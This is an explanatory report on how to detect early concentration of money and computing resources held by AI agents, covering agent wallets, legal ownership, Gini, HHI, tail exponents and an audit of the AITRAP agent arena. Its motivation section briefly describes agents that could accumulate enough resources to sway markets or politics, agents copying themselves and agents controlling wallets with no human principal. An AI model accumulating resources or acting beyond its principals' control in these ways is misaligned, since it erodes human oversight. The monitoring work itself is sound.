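# Detecting early concentration of resources held by AI agents

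## What early concentration among AI agents would look like

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that acts over many steps with some independence. It may search the web, write code, rent a server or pay a supplier without a person approving every move. Such work can require resources: money, computing power (the processor time that software runs on) and accounts with banks, exchanges or cloud companies. Resources are concentrated when a few holders have a large share of the total. Economists have studied concentration in household wealth and in the market shares of firms for more than a century. It could also occur among agents. If large holdings grow faster than small ones, a few agents, or a few of the people behind them, could end up with most of the resources that agents hold.

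### Holding, owning and controlling

Payment companies already sell wallets for agents. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, offers one that lets an agent "hold funds" and spend them within limits the user sets. Circle's *Agent Wallets* explains that the user keeps custody and the agent cannot access the cryptographic keys. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has a similar product with spending caps per session and per transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reported in September that Ant International, a payments group, had introduced a business account that agents can use under set permissions.

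Legally, none of this money belongs to the agent. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) reports that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, which cannot own or transfer assets in their own right. Some American legislators want to write this into statute. Utah has forbidden its government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, according to *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. A bill in Ohio would bar AI systems from owning property, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) for the state legislature.

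An agent's holding is the stock of a resource under its control at a given moment, whoever legally owns it. This differs from the flow of payments that pass through the agent over a period. For example, with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced on 13 November 2026, the agent finds the goods and prepares the purchase, the user approves it, and the charge goes to the user's own card, as ENSafrica's *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026) describes. Such an agent could spend a great deal in a year without ever holding any resources.

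Spending limits make it a little unclear how much an agent holds. Suppose a wallet contains 10,000 dollars and its user lets the agent spend 50 a day. The agent can direct 1,500 dollars over a thirty-day month, and the user can take back the rest at any time. An analyst could record either the balance or the allowance, and either works if it is used for every agent throughout, since switching partway would look like sudden growth or collapse.

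Any count of agents will miss some holdings. As National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* points out, a bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent that logs in with a customer's password from the customer. JPMorgan Chase does not permit such logins, and its new terms will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own.

A wallet's controller is the person, firm or system that decides how it is used, and one controller may control many wallets. Finding the controller can be hard. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household's agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to repair a slow internet connection, and ask how many actors that makes. They distinguish between tying each act to a human principal and sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. Monitoring the power of a few firms requires the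 first, while monitoring AI systems that pursue their own goals requires the second, which is much harder.

Sometimes no human principal can be found. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes an automated newsletter that keeps selling subscriptions and paying its bills after the record of its owners has vanished. He would give the earnings to the owner if the owner can be traced, and otherwise generally to whoever first takes custody of the software. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds cases in which the owner dies while the agent keeps running, or hides behind anonymous corporate structures. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent cut off from its principal would lose its authority to act once its credential expired. Without some rule of this kind, the agent itself controls any wallet left without a principal.

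### Why anyone would want to know early

One reason to detect concentration early is the power that large holdings could bring. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* raises the possibility that AI systems might together hold enough to influence markets, affect political outcomes or withhold resources from human use. Another reason is speed. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) expects agents to trade faster than people can supervise, and points to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. It calls for guardrails to be in place beforehand.

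Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, make a related argument about the people and firms that use agents. A firm with more data can build better agents, which attract more users, who generate more data. They see a chance to act before agents are widely deployed. They also allow for the opposite outcome, in which cheap and capable agents let small firms do what only large ones could do before. Nobody can yet rule that out, so early measurement is useful partly because it could show that resources are not becoming concentrated.

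### How unequal, and by what process

In an invented example, ten wallets hold 60, 15, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 units, 100 in all. The hand calculations from here on use these numbers. The largest wallet has 60 per cent of the total, the largest two together have 75 per cent, and the smallest five together have 9 per cent. Only the largest two hold at least the average of 10 units.

How unequal are these holders? With a complete count the answer is arithmetic, and no inference comes into it. On Base, a blockchain, for instance, the public record of x402, a payment protocol for agents, yields a Gini coefficient of 0.987 among payers, as *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) reports. (The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all have the same, to nearly 1, when one has everything.)

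Explaining how the wallets became unequal requires inference, even when the count is complete. Given the same ten numbers, the wallet at 60 could have reached that level last week and be back at 10 next month, or it could have been gaining on the others for a year.

A fair test for herding among AI agents compares a population's concentration with its own baseline, because concentration can be high even when agents choose independently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats with AI agents the 2006 Music Lab study, in which people chose songs either on their own or after seeing what others had chosen. Across 13 populations of agents, the songs' shares had an average Gini of 0.446 when the agents chose independently, 0.706 under weak social influence and 0.794 under strong influence. The Gini for people choosing independently was 0.187, so an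 analyst who used the human figure as the baseline would have diagnosed herding among agents that had no knowledge of each other's choices. Two of the experiment's worlds could also be about equally unequal while favouring entirely different songs, so a steady Gini is not evidence that the same holders stay on top.

Short observation can also hide changes in the distribution of wealth. In a simulated town of AI agents, the distribution looked nearly static over runs of the usual length, which *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) attributes to the runs ending too soon to show the change.

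### Two meanings of "rich get richer"

Early concentration among AI agents can mean two things. In the first case, all agents' holdings grow at the same percentage rate, so larger holders gain more in absolute terms. In the second, larger holders grow at a higher percentage rate. The size slope is the change in an agent's monthly log growth (the natural logarithm of the ratio of this month's holding to last month's) for each unit increase in log size. The slope is zero in the first case and positive in the second.

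If the slope is zero, an agent that holds 10 and an agent that holds 100 grow at the same rate, say 10 per cent a month. If the slope is 0.02 and the smaller agent again starts at 10 per cent, the larger starts at about 15 per cent.

| Month | Slope 0: small | Slope 0: large | Ratio | Slope 0.02: small | Slope 0.02: large | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
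| 1 | 11.0 | 110.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 115.2 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 121.0 | 10.0 | 12.1 | 133.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 133.1 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 154.1 | 11.5 |

At a slope of zero, the larger agent gains 33.1 units in three months and the smaller gains 3.3, so the gap between them widens from 90 to about 120 units. Concentration does not change, because the larger agent still holds 10 times as much as the smaller one, or 90.9 per cent of their combined total.

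At a slope of 0.02, the logarithm of the ratio grows by 2 per cent every month, so the ratio after t months is 10 raised to the power 1.02^t. It climbs slowly at first, reaching 18.5 after one year, 41 after two and 110 after three. The larger agent's share of the pair's combined resources rises only from 90.9 to 92.0 per cent in the first three months. This is the best argument for watching growth rates as well as shares, because the process is at work from the first month but its effect on shares takes much longer to become visible.

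Human wealth offers a precedent for a slope above zero. *A Study of UK Household Wealth through Empirical Analysis* (2021) finds that the rate of return rises with wealth along a simple curve, which also fits billionaires' returns well. But much of what raises a rich family's returns, such as advisers and access to private investments, may have no counterpart for an AI agent with a spending cap.

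### Luck, ability and size

Three causes can produce the same unequal distribution. The simplest is luck. Suppose sixteen agents start with 16 units each, and a separate fair coin toss decides every month whether each agent's holding doubles or halves. After four months, if the tosses match the odds exactly, one agent has 256 units, four have 64, six have 16, four have 4 and one has 1. The luckiest agent holds 41 per cent of the total of 625, though it was no better than the others. The chance-only baseline is the concentration that arises in this way, when all agents face the same random growth and size gives no advantage. *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration* (2022) notes that in many models of human wealth, random differences in returns are enough to drive concentration arbitrarily high.

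Differences in ability are the second cause. Some agents run on better models or have better tools, so they earn more each month, however much they already hold. Economists call this type dependence. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. In the simulated town, using a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for decisions raised the final Gini by 5.8 per cent and cut median wealth by 22.9 per cent, while switching off the agents' memory made no significant difference to either. That result compares whole runs of the town, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens when strong and weak agents meet in one market.

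Size can also be an advantage, which economists call scale dependence. An agent with more money can rent more computing power, run more copies of itself or pay for a stronger model. Arbel and colleagues stress that agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, and that an AI cannot run without computing power.

Ability and size are easy to confuse as causes of growth, because able agents grow fast and become large. The large agents will therefore be the ones that grew fast, even if size did nothing for them. If an agent loses half its holding by accident, it will keep growing at the old rate if ability drives its growth, but its monthly growth will drop by about 1.4 percentage points if the cause is a size slope of 0.02. Real cases will be harder to interpret, since money can buy ability, and owners' deposits into their agents' wallets look like growth to anyone who sees only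 balances.

Luck, ability or size could each have produced the ten wallets in eighteen months. If luck was the cause, all ten began with equal amounts and went through random monthly growth with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log terms. That produces a spread in log size of about 0.3 × √18, or 1.27, close to the 1.26 among the ten wallets. If ability was the cause, all began with 10, the best agent grew by 10.5 per cent every month and the two worst shrank by 12 per cent. If size was the cause, the largest wallet began with about 18 times as much as the smallest, and a slope of 0.02 increased that to 60 times. All three cases end with the same ten amounts, but the leader is likely to pull further ahead only if ability or size was the cause. If luck was the cause, its prospects are no better than any other agent's.

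### Heavy tails

Holdings of money have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very large values are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. A single holder can therefore have more than most of the others combined. Adult heights, by contrast, cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times as tall as the median person. Two kinds of heavy-tailed distribution are common.

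A log-normal distribution is one in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve:

ln(size) = μ + σz

Here μ is the average log size, σ is the spread of log sizes, and z is a random draw from the standard bell curve. Compounding luck leads to this shape. In the coin example, the holdings 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 are evenly spaced on a log scale, with most agents in the middle and few at either end.

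In a power law, the fraction of holders above a size x falls as a fixed power of x:

share of holders above x = (m / x)^α

The formula applies above some threshold m. Its tail exponent is α (alpha), and a smaller alpha means a heavier tail. In the master's thesis *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, Wagner (2025) calculates that the familiar rule that 20 per cent of people own 80 per cent of the wealth corresponds to an alpha of about 1.16.

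The power law and the log-normal diverge among the largest holders. Under a power law with alpha 1.16, about one in 14 holders above any given size is also above ten times that size. Under a log-normal with a spread of 1.5, the fraction remaining shrinks with each tenfold step. About 6 per cent of holders have more than ten times the median, 0.1 per cent have more than a hundred times, and about two in a million have more than a thousand times.

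Luck can produce either a log-normal or a power-law distribution of holdings, so the shape is only a clue to the process behind it. Random compounding alone gives a log-normal. If compounding shrinks holdings on average but a steady inflow, such as wages or an owner's deposits, adds to them, the distribution can settle into a power law.

Analysts can monitor agents with three kinds of statistics. The Gini coefficient, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and top shares describe how unequal a population is at one moment. The tail exponent describes how extreme its largest holders are, also at one moment. The size slope describes growth, so estimating it requires observing the same agents more than once.

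## Gini, Herfindahl and top shares

Anyone with a list of balances can compute the Gini coefficient, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) and top shares in seconds, so they are the natural starting point for monitoring. But one can rise while another falls, and some change as a population grows even if nothing else about it does.

### Three calculations on the ten wallets

The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two holders' holdings, divided by twice the average holding. The ten wallets (60, 15, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1) form 45 pairs, whose differences add up to 664 units, or 14.76 per pair. The average wallet holds 10 units, so the Gini is 14.76 / 20, or 0.738.

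Many analysts use a slightly different formula, which also compares each wallet with itself. Those ten comparisons all give zero, and they pull the average down to 0.664. The formula is easiest to work by hand in terms of ranks, counted from the smallest holder (rank 1) to the largest (rank n):

Gini = 2 × (sum of rank × holding) / (n × total) − (n + 1) / n

For the ten wallets, the sum of rank times holding is 882, so the Gini is 1,764 / 1,000 − 1.1 = 0.664. Multiplying by n/(n−1), here 10/9, removes each wallet's comparison with itself and gives the corrected Gini, again 0.738. Both versions appear in published work, often without a label, and with ten holders they differ by 0.07.

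The HHI is the sum of the squared percentage shares, which for the ten wallets is 3,600 + 225 + 49 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 3,934 points. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same index, here about 2.5.

A top share is the fraction of the total that the largest holders have. Of the ten wallets, the largest holds 60 per cent of the total and the largest four together hold 87 per cent. Statisticians call the share of a top percentage a quantile contribution. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) explains that they usually estimate it by dividing the sum of the values above a cut-off by the sum of all values. The top ten and the top 1 per cent are the same agents in a population of 1,000, but if the population grows to 10,000, the top 1 per cent becomes 100 agents.

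### What moves each measure

The table below shows six changes to the ten wallets, each made separately to the original holdings. The Gini is uncorrected.

| Change | Gini | HHI | Largest wallet's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.664 | 3,934 | 60.0% |
| The largest takes 5 units from the second largest | 0.674 | 4,434 | 65.0% |
| The five smallest lose all they have (9 units), and the wallets with 7, 5 and 4 gain 3 each | 0.726 | 4,038 | 60.0% |
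| Ten empty wallets join | 0.832 | 3,934 | 60.0% |
| The largest has one good month (log growth of +0.3) | 0.705 | 4,709 | 66.9% |
| The largest has one bad month (log growth of −0.3) | 0.621 | 3,239 | 52.6% |
| All grow for a year with a size slope of 0.02 and no luck | 0.763 | 5,503 | 72.8% |

The HHI depends almost entirely on the largest holder, whose squared share makes up 3,600 of the 3,934 points. When five units move from the second wallet to the first, the HHI rises by 500 points. When half of the holders lose everything to the middle of the population, it rises by only 104 points.

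The Gini has the opposite bias. If d units pass from a poorer holder to a richer one and nobody changes rank, the Gini rises by 2 × d × (the difference in rank) / (n × total), regardless of how much the two already hold. A large transfer between neighbours in the ranking can therefore have little effect, while a small loss at the bottom has a large effect if the units go to someone ranked far above. The corresponding increase in the HHI is 2d(a − b) + 2d², where a and b are the richer and the poorer holder's percentage shares and d is in percentage points, so it depends on the amounts held and not on rank.

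The Gini's greatest weakness for this purpose is its sensitivity to empty wallets. Adding ten empty wallets to the original ten raises it from 0.664 to 0.832, and adding ninety raises it to 0.966, although no holdings change. On most blockchains anyone can open a wallet for free, so a count of wallets may include many that nobody has ever used. An analyst therefore has to set a minimum balance, state it and apply it consistently. A percentage-based top share has the same problem. With ninety empty wallets added, the "top 10 per cent" are the original ten wallets, which hold 100 per cent of the total. The HHI and the share of the largest wallet do not change.

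A Gini coefficient already near its maximum of 1 can rise only slightly as concentration increases. The Gini of 0.987 among x402 payers on Base could rise by at most 0.013, however concentrated payments became.

The last three rows of the table matter most for early detection. A year of steady concentration at a size slope of 0.02 adds 0.099 to the Gini and about 1,570 points to the HHI. But one good month for the largest wallet alone adds 775 points, and random growth with a standard deviation of 0.3 produces months that good quite often. Two in a row would take the HHI to 5,510, about the same level as the year of concentration. The HHI is more sensitive than the Gini to the process an analyst wants to catch, and for the same reason it is more affected by one agent's luck.

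### The merger guidelines as a yardstick

None of these measures has a natural threshold for concern. The best-known official thresholds are the ones American competition authorities apply to mergers. *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated and a change of more than 100 points as a significant increase. The agencies presume that a merger meeting both conditions is unlawful, though the firms can rebut the presumption. They also presume harm when the merged firm would have more than 30 per cent of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100 points.

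Five equal firms have an HHI of 2,000 and six have 1,667, so the guidelines' 1,800 threshold falls between five and six equal competitors. A merger of firms with percentage shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab. If the wallet holding 60% absorbed one holding 1%, the index would rise by 120 points, enough to count as significant under the guidelines.

The agencies set these levels at 1,800 and 100 in 1982, raised them to 2,500 and 200 in 2010 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and returned to the older figures in 2023. Wohlleben (2025) reports that President Trump's FTC chair kept the 2023 version for stability, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treated it as current in October.

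The ten wallets far exceed both merger thresholds, with an HHI more than twice 1,800 points and a leader at twice the 30 per cent share, but this probably means little. The thresholds apply to shares of sales in a relevant market, where buyers can switch between sellers and the worry is that a lack of rivals will raise prices. Agents' wallets do not form such a market, because ten agents that hold money for ten unrelated households do not compete with each other, and their HHI has no bearing on any price. Anyone who applies the thresholds must also decide which agents to count together, and the HHI for one payment network could be very different from the HHI for all agents.

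The 100-point change is even harder to apply to agents, because a merger is a single event that puts two firms under common control, while agents' holdings fluctuate every month. In the table, one ordinary month for one wallet moves the HHI by about 700 points up or down, so an alarm set at 100 would go off almost constantly in a population this small.

In a large population, the guidelines' HHI threshold of 1,800 points is too high to detect concentration early. The HHI can exceed 1,800 only if the largest holder has more than 18 per cent of everything, because the sum of squared shares can never be greater than the largest share. Suppose 10,000 agents begin with equal holdings, which gives an HHI of 1 point, and holdings concentrate until the index reaches 100. They are then as concentrated as if 100 equal agents held everything, yet the index is only one eighteenth of the threshold. The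 threshold could still reasonably serve as a level at which concentration is beyond dispute.

### Small samples and heavy tails

A complete count of the ten wallets has no sampling error, but predicting what the process will do next requires treating them as a sample, either from a larger set of agents or from a process that could have turned out differently.

When one holder has everything and the other n − 1 have nothing, the uncorrected Gini reaches its maximum of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten holders and 0.999 for a thousand. The formula therefore makes small populations look more equal than large ones. Multiplying by n/(n−1) raises the maximum to 1. *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) credits this kind of upward adjustment to a 2003 paper by Deltas and notes that it removes the bias only under particular assumptions about the distribution. In *A Scalable Formula for the Moments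 of a Family of Self-Normalized Statistics*, de la Peña, Yao and Zou (2025) prefer the corrected version as less biased and derive an exact formula for the remaining bias.

The corrected Gini can still be biased in either direction. It is unbiased when holdings follow a gamma distribution, a family of moderately skewed curves. *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* (2025) shows that the estimate is too high on average when the population mixes several gamma distributions. For heavy-tailed distributions, the case that matters most here, it is much too low.

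*Gini estimation under infinite variance* (Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo, 2017) measures how far the estimated Gini falls below the true value when holdings follow a power law. The paper simulates holdings with a tail exponent of 1.1, for which the true Gini is 0.833, and computes the corrected Gini of each sample. The average estimate was 0.711 with 1,000 observations and 0.750 with 10,000. Each further tenfold increase in sample size removed only a quarter to a third of the remaining error, and at ten million observations the average was still 0.802.

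Top shares have the same problem. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) reports simulations with the same exponent, for which the true share of the top 1 per cent is 65.8 per cent.

| Holders in the sample | Average measured Gini (true value 0.833) | Average measured share of the top 1% (true value 65.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 | 40.5% |
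| 10,000 | 0.750 | 48.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.775 | 53.9% |
| 1 million | 0.790 | 58.1% |
| 10 million | 0.802 | 59.2% |

These are averages, and single samples vary widely. With 1,000 holders, the standard deviation of the measured top share is 16 percentage points, and half of samples give a share below 37 per cent.

Small samples usually understate inequality because they miss the largest holders. With a tail exponent of alpha, the top fraction q of holders has a share of the total equal to q raised to the power (alpha − 1)/alpha. At an alpha of 1.1, the top one in a thousand hold 53 per cent of the total. A sample of 1,000 contains one such holder on average, but 37 per cent of samples contain none. A few holders in this group are thousands of times larger than its smallest members, and almost no sample of 1,000 includes one of them. A typical sample therefore shows less inequality than the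 population has, while an occasional sample includes one of the very largest holders and shows much more. Fontanari and colleagues prove that, with tails like this, the distribution of the Gini estimate stays skewed however large the sample is, and never approaches the normal distribution that standard error bars assume.

How much this bias affects measurements of AI agents depends on the tail exponent, alpha, of their resource holdings, and nobody has a dependable figure for it. The bias shrinks quickly as alpha rises above 1 and is weak near 2. Taleb and Douady chose 1.1 as a low value that the evidence on wealth cannot exclude, but they acknowledge that published estimates are nearer 2.

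### Fitting a distribution instead

Fontanari and colleagues recommend first estimating the tail exponent, alpha, and then calculating the Gini from it. For a pure power law the Gini is 1/(2 × alpha − 1). They estimate alpha by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. In their simulation this method gave an average Gini of 0.833 at every sample size. At an alpha of 1.2, the ordinary Gini would need at least 80 million observations to be as likely to fall within 0.02 of the true value as the maximum-likelihood version is with 100.

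Even an unbiased estimate can be imprecise. At an alpha of 1.1, the paper's formula gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the Gini a standard error of 0.05 with 1,000 observations and 0.15 with 100.

The larger risk is that the holdings do not follow a power law. For a power law that begins at the smallest holding, the maximum-likelihood alpha is the number of holders divided by the sum of ln(holding / smallest holding). For the ten wallets, that is 10 / 14.2, or 0.70. The Gini formula then gives about 2.5, which is impossible because a Gini cannot exceed 1. The formula applies only when alpha is above 1, since otherwise the power law has no finite average. Assuming a log-normal distribution instead gives a Gini of 0.63 for the same wallets, whose log holdings have a standard deviation of 1.26. The estimate depends almost entirely on which distribution the analyst assumes, and ten observations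 are too few to show which is better.

A measured Gini of 0.711 among 1,000 agents could come from either a log-normal distribution or a power law. A log-normal distribution with a spread of 1.5 has a true Gini of 0.711, and Fontanari and colleagues got the same average from samples of 1,000 drawn from a power law whose true Gini is 0.833. In the log-normal case the measured Gini has nearly converged, but in the power-law case it will keep climbing as the population grows.

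When no family of distributions seems safe to assume, Fontanari and colleagues propose a cruder correction. They estimate how far the most common value of the sample Gini lies below the true Gini, then add that difference to the sample Gini. In their simulations, with samples of 10 to 2,000, this brought the estimate closer to the true value every time. They advise caution because the correction still requires an estimate of the tail exponent.

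### A growing population looks more unequal

Suppose a payment network has 1,000 agents this year and 10,000 next year, and every agent's holding comes from the same power law with an alpha of 1.1 in both years. On average, the measured Gini will rise from 0.711 to 0.750 and the share of the top 1 per cent from 40.5 to 48.6 per cent, even though the distribution has not changed. Taleb and Douady warn that larger populations and more complete records can create this illusion of structural change in human wealth. The problem is more pressing for agents because their numbers could easily grow tenfold in a year.

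The HHI drifts in the opposite direction, falling as the number of agents grows. Its minimum, reached when all holders are equal, is 1/n, or 10,000/n points, which is 1,000 points for ten holders and 10 points for a thousand. In a population without heavy tails, the HHI falls roughly in proportion to this minimum, so ten times as many agents means about a tenth of the index. With heavy tails it falls much more slowly. For an alpha between 1 and 2, the largest of n holdings typically grows as n^(1/alpha) while the total grows roughly as n. The largest share then shrinks as n^(1/alpha − 1), and the HHI, which depends mostly on the largest shares, shrinks as the square of that. At an alpha of 1.5, ten times as many agents cuts the HHI to about a fifth. As alpha approaches 1, the HHI falls even more slowly, and going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 cuts it by less than half.

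A dashboard that tracked a growing but otherwise unchanged population could show the Gini and the top 1 per cent share rising while the HHI fell. The increase in the number of agents would cause this, but an observer might think that wealth was spreading out at the very top while the bottom fell behind.

An analyst can draw random groups of the same size from each month's agents, say 1,000 at a time, compute the Gini of each group and compare the monthly averages. A random 1,000 of 10,000 agents has the same expected Gini as a population of 1,000 from the same distribution, so the number of agents doesn't affect the comparison. For the HHI, the analyst can also compute the expected value at each population size. Exact formulas for the expected sum of squared shares date back to work that Fuchs and Joffe announced in 1997, according to de la Peña and colleagues, but they require the analyst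 to assume a distribution, with the risks already described.

Neither precaution deals with newcomers who differ from the existing agents. If most new agents arrive with tiny balances, the distribution really has changed, and the Gini will rise even in groups of equal size. Whether that counts as concentration is debatable, since the large holders may have gained nothing. Tracking the original agents separately from later arrivals would show whether they had.

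Splitting the records by platform causes a further error. Taleb and Douady prove that the weighted average of the platforms' top shares can match or understate the top share of the whole, but never overstate it. Suppose five of the ten wallets (60, 15, 4, 2 and 1) are on one platform and the rest (7, 5, 3, 2 and 1) are on another. The top 20 per cent is then one wallet on each platform, holding 73 per cent of the first platform's total and 39 per cent of the second's. Weighted by the platforms' totals, the average is 67 per cent, whereas the top 20 per cent of all ten wallets hold 75 per cent. Counting one controller's several accounts as separate holders also hides concentration, as a later section discusses.

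### The AITRAP audit

*Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to track concentration among live agents with these measures. It audits AITRAP, a public arena that opened in October 2026. The arena has 22 "seats", each occupied by an agent running a different language model. The agents add steps to shared chains of reasoning and earn credits for them. Lei and Lei took ten snapshots between 16 and 25 October, by which time the agents had written about 96,000 steps.

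The audit measures an activity score, which is an agent's accumulated credits after the platform's taxes, refunds and bonuses. The score is not money, and nothing in the paper suggests that agents can spend it outside the arena. Its Gini was 0.582 on 22 October, 0.579 on 24 October and 0.577 on 25 October. The Gini for the number of steps each seat had written was 0.745 on 22 October, so the choice of quantity affects the result far more than three days of change did. The two measures also rank seats quite differently. One seat had a score of 7,782 from only 8 steps, and another had a score of 178 from 3,533.

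The top four seats' share of the score fell from 97.2 per cent on 19 October to 49.4 per cent on 25 October. The top ten still had 92 to 93 per cent in the three later snapshots, so the top four lost share to the seats ranked fifth to tenth, while the bottom twelve remained marginal. Lei and Lei give no Gini for 19 October, but if four of 22 seats have 97.2 per cent, the uncorrected Gini is at least 0.972 − 4/22, or 0.79. It must have fallen by at least 0.2 in six days.

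The platform changed its rules twice in between. On 19 October it narrowed the range of its progressive tax on daily earnings from 0–98 per cent to 25–75 per cent. Two days later it raised the rewards for less common kinds of step and, in the same release, changed how some agents choose what to do next. Lei and Lei rightly decline to attribute the fall to any one of these changes. The tax reform is an unlikely cause, since on its face it helped the biggest earners and hurt the smallest. The size of the fall is also puzzling. Scores accumulate, so unless the platform lowered or recalculated old ones, the combined score of the seats outside the top four must have grown about 35-fold in six days. That could happen in an arena a few days old, but a change in how the platform computes scores would produce the same pattern.

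The first author, Lei Zhenbing, created the platform and deployed the rule changes that the audit studies. He states that he operates none of the 22 seats, yet he posted three test steps through one of them during the audit, and the paper lists that seat as the model he used to help draft it. The second author has no role in the platform. The authors archived much of their data but did not keep the leaderboard for 19 October, so the 97.2 per cent figure is hard for others to check. The audit establishes that an operator's rules can coincide with a halving of the top-four share within a week, but it is very weak evidence on whether agents' resources tend to concentrate by themselves.

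### Why the interval of 0.41 to 0.72 means little

Lei and Lei report a 95 per cent interval of 0.41 to 0.72 for the Gini of 0.577. They had predicted a Gini above 0.7, and they call that prediction inconclusive because the interval includes 0.7.

The interval comes from bootstrapping, which draws a new set of 22 seats at random from the original 22, allowing repeats, and computes the Gini of the new set. This is repeated 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. The variation between these sets is meant to imitate the variation between real samples.

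Lei and Lei describe the 22 seats as the complete population of active participants, so they are not a sample. The Gini of the activity score on 25 October was 0.577, which is conclusively below 0.7 for the arena on that day. An interval could only describe what the Gini might have been if other agents had taken the seats or the nine days had gone differently.

The bootstrap is a poor guide to uncertainty when the distribution has a heavy tail. No resampled set can contain a holder larger than the largest one observed, and in heavy-tailed data the main source of uncertainty is the holder nobody has yet seen. The largest observed holder also has a disproportionate influence on the results. The chance that a given seat is missing from a resampled set of 22 is (21/22)^22, or 36 per cent. In the ten-wallet example, the wallet with 60 units would be missing from 35 per cent of the sets. It would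 appear exactly twice in another 19 per cent, giving those sets two large wallets with about 39 per cent of the total each. The bootstrap results therefore cluster according to how many times the large wallet is drawn, and the ends of the interval mostly reflect that chance count.

Drawing the same seat more than once also biases the bootstrap Gini downward, because the difference between two copies of a seat is zero, as in the self-comparisons that separate 0.664 from 0.738. The bootstrap also treats seats as independent, but the AITRAP seats compete under the same rules. After a public disclosure that some of them belong together, Lei and Lei recomputed the figures with those seats merged, which raised the Gini to 0.625 and the top-four share to 56.7 per cent.

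With 22 holders and a dominant few, it may be impossible to justify a narrow interval around a Gini. It would be more informative to report the exact value for the population, the corrected value and the value without the largest holder. For the ten wallets, these are 0.664, 0.738 and 0.456. Removing the largest wallet lowers the Gini by about 0.2, which gives a fair idea of how much of the measured inequality depends on one agent.

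## Tail exponents and how few agents distort them

A few agents that pull away from the rest will change the tail of the distribution before they change much else. But the tail exponent, alpha, is hard to use as an early signal, because a usable estimate requires hundreds of large holders and some changes in growth take years to reach the far tail.

### What alpha says

In a power law, the proportion of holders above any given size who are also above ten times that size is the same throughout the tail. This proportion is about 3 per cent when alpha is 1.5 and 1 per cent when alpha is 2. Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues call this kind of inequality fractal in *The Dynamics of Inequality* (2016). In an exact power law, the top 0.1 per cent hold the same share of the top 1 per cent's total as the top 1 per cent hold of the top 10 per cent's total.

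The variance of a power law is finite only if alpha is above 2, and the average is finite only if alpha is above 1. Any actual group of agents has a finite average, but when a figure is infinite in theory, it never settles in practice, because rare, enormous holders keep pushing it up as more agents join. When alpha is below 1, Wagner gives the same growth rate for the largest holding and the total, n^(1/alpha) for n holders. The largest holder therefore keeps a substantial share no matter how many others arrive, and the expected HHI settles at 10,000 × (1 − alpha). At an alpha of 0.8 that is 2,000 points, which is above the American merger threshold even with a million agents.

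A pure power law has a Gini of 1/(2 × alpha − 1), which can be derived from its top shares. The richest fraction q of holders has a share q^c, where c = (alpha − 1)/alpha. The Gini is twice the integral of q^c from 0 to 1, minus 1, which equals (1 − c)/(1 + c) and simplifies to the formula above.

| Alpha | Gini | Share of the top 1% | Holders above any size who are above ten times that size |
|---|---|---|---|
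| 1.1 | 0.833 | 65.8% | 7.9% |
| 1.2 | 0.714 | 46.4% | 6.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 21.5% | 3.2% |
| 2.0 | 0.333 | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 3.0 | 0.200 | 4.6% | 0.1% |

A fall in the tail exponent alpha from 1.5 to 1.2 more than doubles the share held by the top 1 per cent, so monitoring should aim to detect changes of this size.

Few real populations follow a power law across their whole range. Wagner finds that British wealth follows one only above roughly 100,000 pounds, and that an exponential curve fits better below that. He attributes this to people with little wealth adding to it mostly through wages, while the wealth of the rich multiplies through assets. Agents could divide in the same way if most live on an allowance and a few reinvest what they earn. The Gini would then depend on both groups, but alpha would depend only on the agents that reinvest.

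### The Hill estimator

The standard way to estimate alpha is the Hill estimator, which applies the maximum-likelihood formula to only the largest k holders:

1. Take the next holder down, the one ranked k + 1, as the threshold.
2. For each of the k holders above it, compute ln(holding / threshold).
3. Average these k logarithms.
4. Divide 1 by the average.

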